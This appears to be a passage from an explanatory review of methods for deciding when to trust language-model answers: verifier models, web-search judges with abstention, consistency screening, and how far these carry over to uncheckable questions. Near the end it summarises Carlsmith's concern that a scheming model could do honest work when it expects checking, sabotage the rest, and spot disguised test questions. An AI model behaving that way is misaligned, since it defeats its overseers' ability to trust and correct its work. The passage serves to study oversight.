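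The test used the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover. Full agreement means all eight separately sampled answers were the same.

| Selector | Coverage | Accuracy of accepted answers | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet as its own verifier | 63% | 83.9% | 70.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| Haiku, with at least one challenge required | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% |
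| Full agreement among eight answers from Sonnet | 72% | 91.5% | 62.5% |

Sonnet was much worse than Haiku at separating right from wrong answers when it verified its own argument, although Haiku is the weaker model. We would expect this if a model tends to miss its own mistakes. Full agreement gave higher accuracy than either version with Haiku, but it took eight model calls per question, compared with about three for the basic version and six for the stricter one.

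The two signals seem to make different mistakes. Full agreement accepted 12 wrong answers, and the stricter version with Haiku accepted only four of those 12 questions. Haiku accepted about the same share of all the prover's wrong answers (13 of 40), so it was no more likely to accept a wrong answer when the samples agreed on it. Accepting only the 107 questions that passed both tests gave 96.3% accuracy at 54% coverage. However, the evidence for independence is weak because it depends on 12 questions.

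The method failed on harder questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, only 15.2% of the answers that Sonnet gave and Haiku accepted were right, compared with 22.3% of the others. Sedoc and colleagues think Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. With a stronger pair, GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, 59.0% of accepted answers were right, compared with 31.0% of the rest.

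Sedoc and colleagues detected this breakdown by comparing the accuracy of accepted answers with that of the other answers, which requires knowing the right answers. Yet they say the breakdown warns users that the verifier has reached its limits, even if those users don't know the right answers. A user who had only the verdicts would have seen an acceptance rate of 31% instead of 77%, and might have taken this for caution.

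#### Searching the web before abstaining

A second model can also bring in evidence from outside both models. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a judge model decides whether another model's answer is true or false. If the judge's token probabilities show enough confidence, the system accepts its verdict. Otherwise, the system searches the web for the question and shows the judge the top three results. If the judge is still too uncertain, it abstains. The trusted subset here contains the judge's verdicts, so confidently and correctly judging an answer false counts as a success.

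The tests used 2,000 questions from each of four sets, answers from two models, and four judge models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers on PopQA, only 44% of its verdicts were right without a search, which is worse than chance, while 88% were right when it used search results for every question. Llama-3.1-8B, judging the same answers, improved from 68% to the same 88%. Using a different model as the judge therefore helped, but outside evidence helped more.

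Searching also let the judge give a verdict more often. With a 20% limit on wrong verdicts, the share of its own Natural Questions answers that Qwen3-8B gave a verdict on rose from 7% to 82%. With a 5% limit, the best judge still covered only 21% of TriviaQA and almost none of Natural Questions. Web pages also aren't fully independent of the model, since models learn from the web and a popular misconception can appear in both.

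Average error rates stayed within the limit in every setting. However, as with Dong and Shinnou's method, the proof applies to thresholds fixed in advance, while Badshah and colleagues got their main results by searching many pairs of thresholds on the same checked answers. They also report a version that corrects for the search.

The guarantee also depends on how answers are marked. Another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, compared each answer with a reference answer to mark it right or wrong. On Natural Questions, with a 15% limit, the 14-billion-parameter judge covered 56% of questions when answers were marked this way, but none when a right answer had to match the reference exactly. Badshah and colleagues attribute the difference to exact matching, which rejects right answers that are worded differently. A model can also mark answers wrongly, so people still have to check a sample of its marks.

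Web pages change, which threatens exchangeability. Badshah and colleagues repeated the searches for two question sets after about three months, and many of the pages they got were different. With the old thresholds, error rates stayed below every limit they tried. For example, the rate on TriviaQA went from 8% to 9% under a 10% limit. They say a new task, answering model or judge would require recalibration.

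### Screening a model by topic

A user without a large set of checked answers can try an easier test. Before asking a difficult question, they ask the model an easy one on the same topic with web search turned off. If it can't answer, they don't rely on it for that topic. If it can, they turn search on, ask the difficult question several times in separate chats, and see how much the answers vary.

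An engineer tried this informally in 2026 by asking four models 640 questions about eight sports leagues. Half the questions asked for a league's total playing time in one season, and the other half asked for the winning score in a final. The models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to the accuracy of their playing times, but the consistency of five repeated answers explained 94% of the variation in average accuracy. This rose to 99.5% after the engineer removed the 12 of 64 cases in which a model had declined to give a winning score. This screening kept cases with wrong scores, so it tested only whether a model was willing to answer.

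These percentages exaggerate how well the procedure would work elsewhere. Accuracy was measured by how close an answer came to the true number, and both accuracy and consistency were calculated from the same five answers. Suppose the true number is 100 and four answers are exactly right. If the fifth is 70, average accuracy is 94% and the standard deviation is 14% of the mean. If it is 40, accuracy falls to 88% and the standard deviation rises to 30% of the mean. So when most answers are right and one is not, accuracy and consistency move together almost automatically.

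The dangerous case is a model that gives the same wrong answer every time. This happened for some of the least-known leagues, and the screening was meant to remove such cases. But the 640 questions cover only eight sports leagues, and the half of the data reserved for testing asked the same question about the same leagues. The result is a reason to try the procedure on other subjects, such as medicine or law, but it doesn't establish an error rate for them or for other leagues.

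### Questions that nobody can check

All these methods need some checked answers, if only to show that the method works. When answers take a lot of work to check, a small random audit may be enough. Forecasts can be checked later, although by then the model may have been replaced. But for some questions nobody can establish the right answer, so trust in the model's confidence has to be based on its calibration on questions that people can check.

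Joe Carlsmith discusses a case of this in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), which asks whether AI systems could safely do much of the research on making AI systems behave as people intend. People would have to evaluate the work by judging either the results or the process that produced them. Carlsmith thinks this is easier for experimental research, which people can evaluate much as they do other science. It is harder for conceptual research, such as arguments about how systems with far greater capabilities would behave, because experiments and formal proofs often can't settle the matter. He hopes AI systems can first do experimental research that people can check, and that this will provide better ways to evaluate the rest. For example, it could reveal how training on checkable tasks affects a model's behaviour on other tasks.

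Carlsmith takes seriously the objection that a model might be scheming, meaning that it hides aims of its own. Such a model could do honest work when it expected people to check and sabotage the rest. Its record on checked questions, however long, would then be no evidence about the others. One possible reply is to mix in questions that look uncheckable but whose answers people secretly know. This restores exchangeability only if the model can't tell which questions these are, and a more capable model may be better at telling.

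Even without any deception, a selector that works on checkable questions may fail on uncheckable ones, because the checkable ones may be easier. People can test for this by using the selector's accuracy on an easy set of checkable questions to predict its accuracy on a harder set, then checking the prediction against the answers. Sedoc and colleagues' results amount to such a test. On GPQA Diamond, 84.2% of the answers Haiku accepted were right, 32 percentage points more than among the answers it didn't accept. Someone who relied on that record for Humanity's Last Exam would have trusted a group of answers of which 15.2% were right, a lower rate than among the answers Haiku didn't accept.
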